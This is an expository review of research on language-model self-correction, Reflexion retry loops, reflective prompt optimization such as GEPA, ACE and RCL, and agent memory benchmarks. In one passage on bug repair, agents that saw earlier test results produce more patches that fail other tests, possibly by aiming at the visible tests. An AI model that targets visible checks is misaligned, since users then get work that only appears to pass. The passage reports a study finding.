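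Li also asked each model to point to the faulty step and then gave it that location as a hint. GPT-3.5's corrections fell from 45 to 26 out of 168, and Claude's fell from 43 to 19 out of 148. DeepSeek's rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, but these numbers are too small to show much. A wrong location can keep a model working on a correct step, which starting over would avoid.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged their own answers with 70% to 87% accuracy and revised only those they rejected. Their judgment was accurate enough that the revisions fixed more answers than they broke. But the models became increasingly likely to reject right answers as the rounds went on.

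### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

The best case for unaided correction comes from problems whose answers are easy to check. In Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the task is to make every clause of a formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Take the formula

(A or not B) and (B or C) and (not A or not C)

and the proposed answer A = true, B = false, C = true. The first two clauses hold and the third fails, so something in the third has to change. Setting A to false satisfies all three. With 20 variables there are about a million possible answers, but checking one of them still means reading each clause once. The check also shows where the problem is.

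Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models a second pass on SAT and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level problems. The fix and break rates follow from their published counts:

| Model | SAT fix rate | SAT break rate | HLE fix rate | HLE break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
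| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Preview on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

The SAT results show real self-correction, because the models kept nearly all of their right answers and corrected at least half of the wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

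Accuracy also rose for every model on HLE, by 1 to 7 points, but for a different reason. Four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, and gained overall only because they had started with so few right answers. A model that replaced its answers to five-option questions with random guesses would fix 20% of its errors and lose 80% of its right answers, and several of these models were not far from those rates.

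Between these extremes, the gain from a second pass depended on how easy the answers were to check. Stav and colleagues had two strong models rate how easy it was to check answers in each subtask of a difficult reasoning benchmark, and the ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain. When a task has no clear standard, a second pass can lower the score. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score dropped from 0.99 to 0.89.

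Stav and colleagues did not compare the second pass with other uses of the same amount of computation, so some of the gains may come from more reasoning. For SAT, a short program checks an answer faster and more reliably than any language model. Unaided correction is more useful for tasks with explicit requirements that are hard to turn into code, such as a timetable with conditions written in ordinary language.

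### When most attempts are wrong

Whether a second pass helps also depends on how well the model handles the particular question. In the doctoral dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) studied this with GPT-3.5 and found similar results with Llama-2 and Mixtral, all models from 2023. Asking a model to try again can hint that its first answer was wrong, so Yang avoided repeated requests. The model answered each question four times independently, wrote a critique of each answer, and gave a final answer after reading all four answers and critiques. In a control condition, it read the four answers without critiques.

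Critiques raised an automatic quality score from 60.7 to 72.8 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. But they lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 76.2% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document.

Yang then sorted the HotpotQA questions by the share of sampled answers that were right. For this analysis, Yang used ten answers per question and drew some of them from slightly altered versions of the question, to get enough wrong answers at every level of difficulty. Critiques helped when the share of right answers was below about 50% for hard questions, 30% for medium ones and 20% for easy ones, and did harm when it was higher.

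Part of this pattern is inevitable, since accuracy cannot rise when every answer is already right or fall when every answer is already wrong. The rest has to do with how the model chose among its ten answers. It usually chose the most common one without critiques, but did so less often with them, which helps only if the most common answer is wrong. An average over many questions can hide such differences. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), rounds of reflection on competition problems sharply raised the success rate of some attempts and left others unchanged or worse.

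### Testing whether a task needs outside feedback

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and results differ so much between models and tasks that published figures are a poor guide to a new combination of the two. Testing one directly takes a few hundred tasks with known answers. The first prompt should state every requirement and ask for reasoning. A second, neutral prompt should then ask the model to review all of its answers, right and wrong. The share of wrong answers it fixes and the share of right answers it breaks show whether the review helps. Comparing the result with a vote over fresh samples, using the same amount of computation, shows whether voting would help more.

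If the second pass doesn't help, the next step is to find out what is missing. This part of the test uses only the wrong answers. The model retries them first with no new information, then after being told that its answer is wrong, and then with an accurate description of the error. Suppose a model gets 240 of 300 tasks right, and its second pass fixes 9 answers and breaks 12. Of the 60 wrong answers, a fresh attempt fixes 10, telling the model that its answer is wrong fixes 12, and describing the error fixes 40.

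This model can repair most of its errors but cannot find them, so a critic is worth trying. With perfect critiques it would get 280 tasks right. A real critic will do less well, because it will miss some errors and object to some right answers. If telling the model only that an answer was wrong had fixed nearly 40 errors, a reliable evaluator would be enough, without written comments. If even accurate descriptions of the errors had fixed only 15, the model would lack the ability to make the repairs, and a better critic would not help.

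The fewer errors a model makes, the less precisely its fix rate can be measured. With 60 wrong answers, a measured fix rate of 15% has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. Li had only 30 of the strongest model's errors to test, and the measured fix rate of 17% had a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 35%. Testing a strong model therefore requires a larger or harder set of tasks to produce enough errors.

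When no answer key is available, Yang suggests checking how much several samples agree. If they agree, a second pass is unlikely to help. If they differ, it may be worth trying, especially on a hard question. This rule misses errors the model makes consistently, because the samples will agree on the same wrong answer.

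## Writing down why an attempt failed and trying again

After a failed attempt, an agent can start over immediately, or it can first write down what it thinks went wrong and read that note before trying again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) turned the second option into a general procedure for frozen models, and researchers studying written self-reflection still compare their methods with it. Unlike intrinsic self-correction, the procedure begins with a judgment that the attempt failed. The model still has to explain the failure itself, and its explanation may be wrong.

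### The procedure

Reflexion divides the work among an actor, which attempts the task, an evaluator, and a reflection writer. The actor and the writer can be the same frozen model with different prompts. Each round goes as follows:

1. The actor attempts the task with any stored reflections in its prompt.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a success or a failure. A success ends the loop.
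3. The writer reads the attempt, the score and the stored reflections, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do next time.
4. The program adds this account to the memory and drops the oldest one if the memory is full.
5. The task resets to its starting state, and the actor tries again.

If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the first three reflections, the fourth attempt comes from π(y | x, s₁, s₂, s₃). Shinn and colleagues kept up to three reflections for household tasks and question answering. For programming they kept one, and the actor also saw its previous program and the test results. They kept so few because models at the time could process only a limited amount of text. The reflections are also short. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which uses a version of this loop, limits each one to five sentences.

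The memory lasts for one task and starts empty on the next. Later sections cover keeping lessons across tasks and training the model that writes them.

### One task, two attempts

An example from the paper uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which the agent types commands and reads the replies. The task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent searches the drawers and then goes to desk 1, where it sees a mug and a desk lamp. It picks up the mug and plans to look for a lamp, although there is one on desk 1. It goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, says that it has found one, and twice enters the command to use it. Both times the reply is "Nothing happens", and the attempt fails.

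According to the stored reflection, the agent failed because it searched in the wrong order: "I should have looked for the desklamp first, then looked for the mug." The reflection also records that the lamp was on desk 1 and includes a plan to go there. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

The reflection helped even though its diagnosis, that the steps were in the wrong order, was incorrect. The second attempt succeeded by taking the mug first and using the lamp afterwards, so the order was not the problem. The first attempt had failed because the agent walked away from the lamp. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location, which was also in the transcript of the first attempt.

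### Choosing an evaluator

ALFWorld signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has become hopeless, so the loop needs a rule for when to stop. Shinn and colleagues ended an attempt if the agent repeated the same action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. They also tried having a language model classify the attempt. Their rule requires no knowledge of the solution, so it would work in real use wherever the environment can confirm success.

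For HotPotQA, the evaluator compared each answer with the answer key. For programming, the model wrote up to six unit tests, which check that a function returns the right output for a given input. It revised its program until the program passed these tests or the model ran out of attempts, and the benchmark's hidden tests scored only the final version. A programming assistant could also write such tests in real use, but it can get them wrong.

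### The results in 2023

With the rule as evaluator, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 attempts, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that retried without reflections. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the accuracy of GPT-4 with a search tool rose from 39% to 51%. To separate the effect of the written reflection from that of remembering the last attempt, Shinn and colleagues gave the model the relevant documents and replayed its last attempt in the prompt. Adding a reflection raised accuracy by a further 8 points.

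These scores count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On HotPotQA, the loop also stopped at the first answer that matched the answer key, so the break rate was zero. The baseline without reflections also retried, but it reportedly solved none of the questions it first got wrong, even at a temperature of 0.7. That is surprising given how random its output was, and a later experiment with a different model found otherwise.

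The programming results compare Reflexion with a single program from GPT-4. The last two columns show how reliable the model's own tests were:

| Problems | GPT-4 | Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed | Right, among programs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1% | 40% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16% | 59% |
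| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |

The 91% on HumanEval became the method's best-known result. The score counts one submitted program per problem, but Reflexion could write and test several drafts before submitting, while GPT-4 had only one attempt. A smaller experiment on the 50 Rust problems gives a fairer comparison. When the model revised its programs using its own tests but wrote no reflections, it scored 60%, the same as with a single attempt. Adding reflections raised the score to 68%, which is four more problems solved.

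On the Python version of MBPP, Reflexion scored lower than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues blamed wrong programs that passed the model's own tests. Those programs would have been wrong without the retry loop too, so false passes limit the gain but cannot push the score below the baseline. The Rust version of MBPP had the same rate of false passes, and Reflexion raised the score there. Unless the drop in Python was chance variation between runs, the loop must have changed right programs into wrong ones. It had many opportunities to do so, because 59% of the programs that failed the model's tests were right. Shinn and colleagues consider these false alarms the lesser problem, because the model may recognize a bad test and leave the program alone.

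Reflection did even worse without any tests, scoring 52% on the 50 Rust problems, eight points below a single attempt. The model could not tell when a program was correct, so it kept editing programs that already worked.

Reflexion also did not improve results in two other experiments. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without it. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a request, the researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving. They concluded that the method works poorly on tasks that require varied exploration.

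### Against a plain retry

A plain retry gives the agent another attempt without any information about the last one. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared plain retries with Reflexion on three current models, allowing up to six attempts per task. Both methods started from the same first attempt, so neither could benefit from a luckier start. The tasks came from WebShop and from MiniWoB, a collection of small exercises in using web pages.

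| Model | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

Reflexion did better in four of the six settings and worse in two. The 16-point gain on WebShop is well beyond chance, so the 2023 failure there did not hold for every later model. Whether reflection helped depended more on the model than on the tasks.

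Bai and colleagues also compared Reflexion with plain retry on the two original benchmarks, using GPT-4o-mini. On HotPotQA, plain retry correctly answered 14 of the 64 questions that the model first got wrong, which brought its final accuracy to 50%, compared with 49% for Reflexion. On ALFWorld, Reflexion solved 76.1% of the tasks and plain retry 74.6%, a difference of two tasks. Each method solved more than a dozen tasks that the other missed. Reflexion did not improve after the third attempt.

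The advantage that written reflections showed over transcripts in 2023 has also become doubtful. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to repair real bugs in Python projects and retried each one under five conditions. One condition gave the model a shortened transcript of the failed attempt. Another gave it a "lesson", its own account of the suspected files, the cause and the next steps, written from that same transcript. A third gave it a "digest", a list of failing tests, error messages and edited files extracted by a program.

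| Given to the retry | Passed the bug's tests | Also failed no other test that the official fix passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | 28.2% |
| Transcript | 39.2% | 33.1% |
| Lesson | 37.2% | 35.6% |
| Digest | 35.4% | 30.4% |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | 30.9% |

Every form of memory did better than a plain retry, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The lesson did no better than the transcript on the bug's own tests and slightly better on each project's full test suite. It also needed an extra model call, which raised the cost of a retry by about 40%. Agents were more likely to produce patches that failed other tests if they had seen the earlier test results, perhaps because they aimed at the visible tests, though the numbers are small. These results don't directly conflict with the 2023 experiment, which added a reflection to a replayed attempt rather than replacing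 the transcript with a lesson.

Much of the apparent benefit came from getting the agent to edit source files at all. Without memory, 31% of retries ended without editing any source file, compared with 14% of retries with the transcript. Among retries that edited the right file, success rates were similar, at 44% without memory, 46% with the transcript and 47% with the lesson. Telling the agent only that the previous attempt had failed made no significant difference. Differences between bugs mattered far more than memory, since 63 of the 181 failures stayed unsolved in all five conditions. Ye and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a 7-point gain would take roughly two to six times as many tasks.

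Reflection has a clearer advantage when the verdict shows what to change. In *DecompGym* (2026), agents write programs that solve large optimization problems by breaking them into smaller ones, and an audit checks the method as well as the result. Of 119 cases where the first attempt failed, one retry with reflection solved 94 and one fresh attempt solved 67. After the audit rejected a method, the next attempt passed the audit in 42 of 44 cases with reflection, compared with 40 of 101 for fresh attempts. Most of the reflection retries that failed used an acceptable method but produced a solution that was not good enough, a verdict that gives little indication of what to change.

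The retries with reflection in *DecompGym* also received the previous program, which may account for some of their lead. With ten attempts allowed, the lead shrank from 27 cases to 7. Reflection can therefore help more when few attempts are practical. *RMSWeb* (2026) used reflection to collect successful training examples from more than 1,500 web tasks that had failed once. By the fifth round, 33.6% of the tasks had produced two successes with reflection, compared with 20.9% without it.

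### Below the base model

*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Reflexion as a baseline for a method that trains the model itself. With Qwen3-8B, Reflexion beat the base model on four of five tool-use benchmarks and raised the average score from 40.2 to 44.7. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, the score rose from 26.2 to 34.5. But on VitaBench, which has the longest tasks of the five, the score fell from 11.4 to 6.8. VitaBench covers deliveries, in-store services, travel bookings, and tasks that combine them. About three quarters of the fall came from in-store services, where the score dropped from 24.8 to 11.0.

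Dong and colleagues attribute the fall to the model critiquing its own failed attempt. If a tool returns a wrong result in the correct format, nothing in the transcript contradicts the agent's plan, and the reflection tends to restate that plan. This explanation is plausible, but the scores don't test it, and another of the paper's results fits it poorly. On a version of VitaBench with faulty and misleading tool results, Reflexion scored 7.8 and the base model 3.3. When the simulated users were ambiguous or contradicted themselves, Reflexion scored 0.2, against the base model's 5.5.

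The break rate would again have been zero with a reliable verdict, so the fall on VitaBench suggests that the loop did not have one there. Differences between runs may also contribute to the fall, because Dong and colleagues took most of their baseline scores from earlier papers.

### What bad reflections look like

Some reflections are too vague to act on. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined existing logs of Reflexion runs and found a function that failed its tests nine times. In all nine reflections, the model wrote that the program did not update the two bounds of its search, but it never identified which input made the program loop forever. In WebShop runs where the reflections had become repetitive, 56% of the reflections described the mistake, such as clicking on the wrong item, without identifying which size, color or price requirement the agent had missed.

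Other reflections are specific but identify the wrong cause. For *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,821 recorded attempts and labeled where and why each had gone wrong. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B could nearly always tell whether an attempt left room for improvement, but each wrote a fully correct reflection for fewer than 30% of the attempts. Identifying the cause was the hardest part. Even when it was shown the faulty steps, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of failure only 56% of the time. Only fully correct reflections were strongly associated with avoiding the same failure later. The agent with the mug was lucky that its mistaken reflection also contained the lamp's location.

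In the repair experiment, by contrast, finding the right file was seldom hard. In 93% of cases, the lesson named a file that the official fix changes. Retries succeeded 38% of the time when the lesson listed such a file first, and 35% when it did not.

A wrong or vague reflection can also lead the agent to repeat the same approach. Dixit and colleagues looked at 50 ALFWorld tasks that had needed at least one reflection. In 16 of them, at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of earlier ones. These 16 tasks took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for the others, though harder tasks would produce both more attempts and more near-copies. The paper also reports that none of the 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the right object. In one task about a mug and a coffee machine, all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. A mismatch between the old logs and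 the list of tasks could produce this result, so it needs checking, but a mismatch would not affect the count of near-copies.

Retries often fail even when the agent changes its actions. In Bai and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, showing the agent its reflections cut exact repeats of a failed sequence of actions from about 38% of retries to 11%. No exact repeat succeeded, and only 19% of the changed attempts did.

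Several remedies have a program do part of the reflection writer's work. Dixit and colleagues had a program extract the commands that had failed and put them in the reflection prompt. The reflections became far less repetitive, but the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, compared with 2 when it had no memory. In *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) found that their agent, which operated web pages, would repeat a mistake its reflection had just described, fail to follow the new plan as far as the step it was meant to correct, or alternate between two wrong actions. They therefore stored each reflection as a step number and a replacement action, and had the program carry out the replacement and block clicks that had already failed at that step. On 11 tasks that spanned several screens, success rose from 73.5% on the first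 attempt to 87.3% after five.

Another remedy is to sometimes hide the reflections. When Bai and colleagues withheld them from a random quarter of the ALFWorld retries, the agent solved 81.3% of the tasks, compared with 76.1% when it always saw them. The difference could be due to chance. They then built a scheduler, VEX², in which a language model reads the failed attempts, lists several possible strategies, and divides the remaining attempts among them. VEX² beat plain retry in all six main settings, by 1.6 to 17 points. The comparison matched the number of attempts but not the number of tokens.

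## Turning reflections into standing instructions

Reflexion's memory starts empty on each new task. A note that the desk lamp is on desk 1 would be useless in another room, but the model could also apply a more general lesson from the same failure, which is to look around before walking away. A developer can carry such a lesson to new tasks, with the weights still frozen, by adding it to the standing instructions, the text that goes into the model's input every time.

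Reflective prompt optimization automates this step by having a model read records of failures and rewrite the instructions to prevent them. A sensible-looking rewrite can still make results worse, so the method also has to test each one. *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) builds this testing into a search over many versions of a prompt.

### From a failure to a new prompt

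One of the test systems answers HotpotQA questions in several steps. It searches Wikipedia, summarizes what it found, writes a second search query, and answers after reading the new results. Each step calls the same frozen model with a different prompt. The prompt for the second query began as one line, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query", with no instruction to look for what the first search had missed.

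GEPA starts with a pool that contains only these original prompts, and scores them on a set of validation examples. It then repeats five steps until it has used up its budget of rollouts:

1. Pick a version of the system from the pool as the parent, and pick one of its prompts to change. The prompts take turns.
2. Run the parent on three training examples. Record what the chosen step read and wrote, the final score, and any written feedback from the evaluator.
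3. Show a model the current prompt and these records, and have it work out what went wrong and write a new prompt.
4. Run the same three examples with the new prompt, and discard it if the average score has not risen.
5. Otherwise, add the new version to the pool and score it on every validation example.

At the end, GEPA returns the version with the highest average validation score.

The written feedback contains information that a score leaves out. On HotpotQA, a program lists the relevant documents that the search has not yet found. For code, the feedback can be the compiler's error message, which an ordinary reward would reduce to zero. The rewriting model is also instructed to keep any specialized facts it finds in the records, because the generator may not have them later.

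The one-line prompt grew into a page of advice, which includes not paraphrasing the question and searching for a related entity that the first summary mentions only indirectly. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the whole region, the next query should name the region. With GPT-4.1 mini as the generator, the HotpotQA score rose from 38.00% to 69.00%. Part of this gain is probably due to how little the original prompt explained, so a carefully written first prompt might have made the gain smaller.

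Across six tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 12.19 points and Qwen3-8B's by 9.62. The GPT-4.1 mini runs cost $86 in total. The budgets for Qwen3-8B ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score prompts on validation examples.

Taking the prompts in turn is a crude way to choose which one to change, because a different step may have caused the failure. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) object in *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems* that GEPA relies on a model's unguided judgment to decide which step was at fault. Their method works backward from the correct answer. For each step, a model infers what the earlier steps should have produced, then revises a limited number of instructions to bring the actual outputs closer to those targets.

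### Choosing the parent

The obvious parent is the prompt with the highest average, but a search that always picks it tends to keep refining one idea. GEPA asks which prompts are best on each validation example. Suppose that the pool holds three prompts:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

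A and C tie for best on example 1, B is best on example 2, and A is best on example 3. GEPA then removes every dominated prompt. One prompt dominates another if it does at least as well on every example and better on at least one, so A dominates C and GEPA removes C. A leads on two examples and B on one, so GEPA draws A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. B and C have the same average score, but GEPA keeps B because it beats A on example 2.

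GEPA scores each prompt once per example, so under this rule one lucky answer can keep a poor prompt eligible for sampling. This mostly wastes rollouts, since GEPA chooses the final prompt by its average score.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA's rule for choosing prompts on four tasks with Qwen3-8B, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Always choosing the best prompt raised the average score by 6.05 points, and beam search, which works from the top four prompts, raised it by 5.11. GEPA's rule raised it by 12.44 and did best on all four tasks.

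GEPA can also make a new version by merging two old ones. If one line of descent has improved the query prompt and another has improved the answer prompt, the merged system takes the better prompt from each. Merging raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 65.22 to 66.36 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 54.85 to 52.40. Most of the loss came from IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions about the form of an answer. Qwen3-8B's score there fell from 38.61 to 28.23. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the timing of the merges, because they used the same merge settings for both models. The prompts may also depend on each other, so that two that worked well in their original systems work badly together.

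### Using the prompt with another model

An evolved prompt is ordinary text, so a developer can give it to a different generator. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the unchanged prompts that Qwen3-8B had evolved for its own use. GPT-4.1 mini's average score across six tasks rose by 9.00 points, about three quarters of the gain from evolving prompts on GPT-4.1 mini itself. Half of the total gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose by 27.67 points, and the other five tasks gained 5.3 points on average. On HoVer, which involves finding the documents needed to check a claim, GPT-4.1 mini did better with Qwen3-8B's prompts (54.67) than with its own (51.67).

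Transfer between models is plausible because much of the advice concerns the task. For example, a second search should look for missing documents whichever generator is used. The experiment covers only one pair of models and only transfer from the weaker to the stronger, but that is the direction that saves money.

An evolved prompt may contain private details, so it is worth reading before sharing. On PUPA, the generator has to rewrite private requests so that an outside model can help without receiving personal information. Successive prompts raised the validation score from 82.26 to 90.99, 94.44 and 94.67. A later prompt in the series gave examples of details to hide, including a person's name, a place and the name of a software system, apparently copied from the training requests. The prompt isn't sent to the outside model, but anyone given a copy could read those details.

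### Adding lessons one at a time

A developer can also keep a list of lessons and change only a few entries at a time. In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2024), an agent attempted a set of training tasks, using Reflexion for retries. A model then compared failed and successful attempts, looked for patterns across groups of successes, and edited a list of insights by adding, rewording, upvoting or downvoting them. On each new task, the agent received the insights and some of its past successes, and made one attempt. It solved 59% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 54% for Reflexion in the paper's own runs, but Reflexion did better on WebShop.

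The insights also helped on a related task. GPT-4 adapted the HotpotQA insights to FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia. The agent succeeded on 70% of tasks with the adapted insights and 63% without them. When GPT-4 adapted the insights without seeing worked examples of the new task, the success rate was 65%.

A model that rewrites its whole list of notes at every update can destroy the list in one step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. Using an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, the agent had built up 18,282 tokens of notes by step 60, and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

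The ACE method stores lessons as separate entries in a "playbook". Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped and how often it did harm. As it works, the generator marks entries as useful or misleading. A second model call, the reflector, draws lessons from the attempt, and a third, the curator, turns them into a few new or corrected entries. An ordinary program merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so the remaining entries keep their exact wording.

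With DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA reached 46.4. ACE still scored 57.2 when the reflector had no access to the correct answers, because running the code shows whether it works. Labeling items in financial reports gives no such signal. On that task, updating the playbook with the correct answers raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7%, but updating it without them lowered accuracy to 67.3%.

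The two groups disagree about how long prompts should be. Agrawal and colleagues count it as an advantage that their prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, an optimizer that fills the prompt with worked examples. Zhang and colleagues argue that short prompts lose details an agent needs, though they concede that HotpotQA may need only brief advice. The right length therefore seems to depend on how many separate facts the task involves, since an agent that uses many apps, for example, has to know the quirks of each one.

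### Forgetting and instability

Editing entries separately prevents the sudden collapse, but a new entry can still interfere with an old one. Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, treat this as the same problem that arises when training on new data damages a network's old abilities, and they borrow remedies from ordinary training. Starting from a simplified ACE, their method, RCL, makes several additions:

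- It diagnoses failures on up to three tasks before each edit, so that one odd case has less influence.
- It runs each task three times and, where possible, compares a success with a failure.
- It returns to tasks that failed earlier, until the agent passes them repeatedly or keeps failing.
- It keeps a log of past edits and the reasons for them, so that the editing model does not undo a useful change two rounds later.

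In a separate run that does not count toward the score, RCL also has the agent note which playbook entries it consulted. Each diagnosis must distinguish a gap in the playbook from bad luck. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the diagnoses and edits for two smaller agents, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano. The other two benchmarks are BrowseComp+, which tests web research, and RewardBench2, where the model picks the best of several responses.

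| Task and agent | Starting prompt | GEPA | ACE | RCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld normal, Flash Lite | 78.0 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 89.3 |
| AppWorld normal, Nano | 81.5 | 76.2 | 86.9 | 89.1 |
| AppWorld challenge, Flash Lite | 64.3 | 62.6 | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| AppWorld challenge, Nano | 75.8 | 66.7 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| BrowseComp+, Flash Lite | 28.9 | 35.3 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| BrowseComp+, Nano | 40.7 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
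| RewardBench2, Flash Lite | 75.9 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 82.4 |
| RewardBench2, Nano | 67.2 | 76.5 | 62.7 | 69.8 |

GEPA scored below its starting prompt in three of the eight settings, and ACE did in one. RCL always improved on the starting prompt, though GEPA clearly beat it in the last row. Vassilyev and colleagues suggest that step-by-step rules of the kind ACE collects hinder the model when it only has to make a judgment. They ran GEPA in its lightest configuration, so a larger budget might have helped it. BrowseComp+ has 150 test questions, which gives each score a standard error of about four points, so the smaller differences there could easily be chance.

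To study forgetting, they tested the playbook on the same 57 AppWorld tasks throughout training. With each of the additions, the agent solved every task at some point during the 30 rounds, but never all of them with one playbook. Even with full RCL, the agent failed an average of 12.8% of the tasks after solving them within the previous five rounds. Returning to old failures mattered most for Nano on BrowseComp+. Without it, RCL's score fell from 51.3 to 33.3, well below the starting prompt's score. With Flash Lite, removing it raised the score slightly.

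These remedies matter less when a person has already written good instructions. Starting from an empty playbook on the AppWorld challenge tasks, ACE scored 44.2 and RCL scored 72.4. They differed by 0.9 points when they began with the best of three starting playbooks.

### Keeping the history instead

All these methods assume that a distilled lesson is more useful than the record it came from. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with CL-Bench, a benchmark of six sequences of 12 to 120 related problems. (The similarly named CL-bench is an unrelated benchmark that, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), tests the use of new knowledge supplied in the prompt.) In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, and a correct answer scores higher the fewer exploratory queries the agent makes. The database stores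 prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, and an agent that remembers this needs fewer queries later.

A strong model can score well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues also run each system with its memory switched off. They define the gain as

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%. The simplest memory tested keeps the whole history of earlier problems in the input. The table below compares it with three other kinds of memory, all using GPT-5.4. The score column measures every system against GPT-5.4 without memory, while the gain measures each system against its own starting point.

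| Memory | Score | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves ten at a time | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| ACE | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits itself | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The full history did much better than ACE or the notepad, and cost less than a third as much as ACE. It was not clearly better than Mem0, since its 95% confidence interval was ±9.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history had the highest gain of any system, 25.4%, compared with 18.2% with the notepad. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with the notepad than with the full history.

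The averages combine very different results on individual tasks. ACE had the highest score of all on fixing bugs in two Python projects. It gained almost nothing on a radio task in which the agent has to remember transmitters that have gone silent, but the full history more than doubled GPT-5.4's score on that task. The task depends on exact frequencies, which a playbook of general strategies may well leave out.

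CL-Bench also favors the full history because its sequences are fairly short. If each problem adds 5,000 tokens, the fortieth begins with 195,000 tokens of history, and the total text the model processes grows with the square of the number of problems. A system that runs for months will eventually need to condense its history or retrieve only parts of it. *SCLATE* (2026), which simulated 30 workdays, found that every memory system it tested did better than no memory, but none was best for every model. This is compatible with the CL-Bench result because *SCLATE* compared the memory systems with no memory rather than with the full history.

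### Long prompts and stale lessons

Playbooks can also become too long. *ExpeL* could fit its whole list of insights into the input, but its developers expected that an agent that kept learning would have to retrieve only some of them. Cost is the smaller problem, since providers charge less for text they have already processed and cached. Zhang and colleagues found that 91.8% of ACE's input tokens came from a cache, which cut input costs by 82.6%. However, caching doesn't keep a long input from distracting the model. *GenericAgent* (2026) cites evidence that models have more trouble using information in the middle of a long input, where irrelevant text also competes for their attention.

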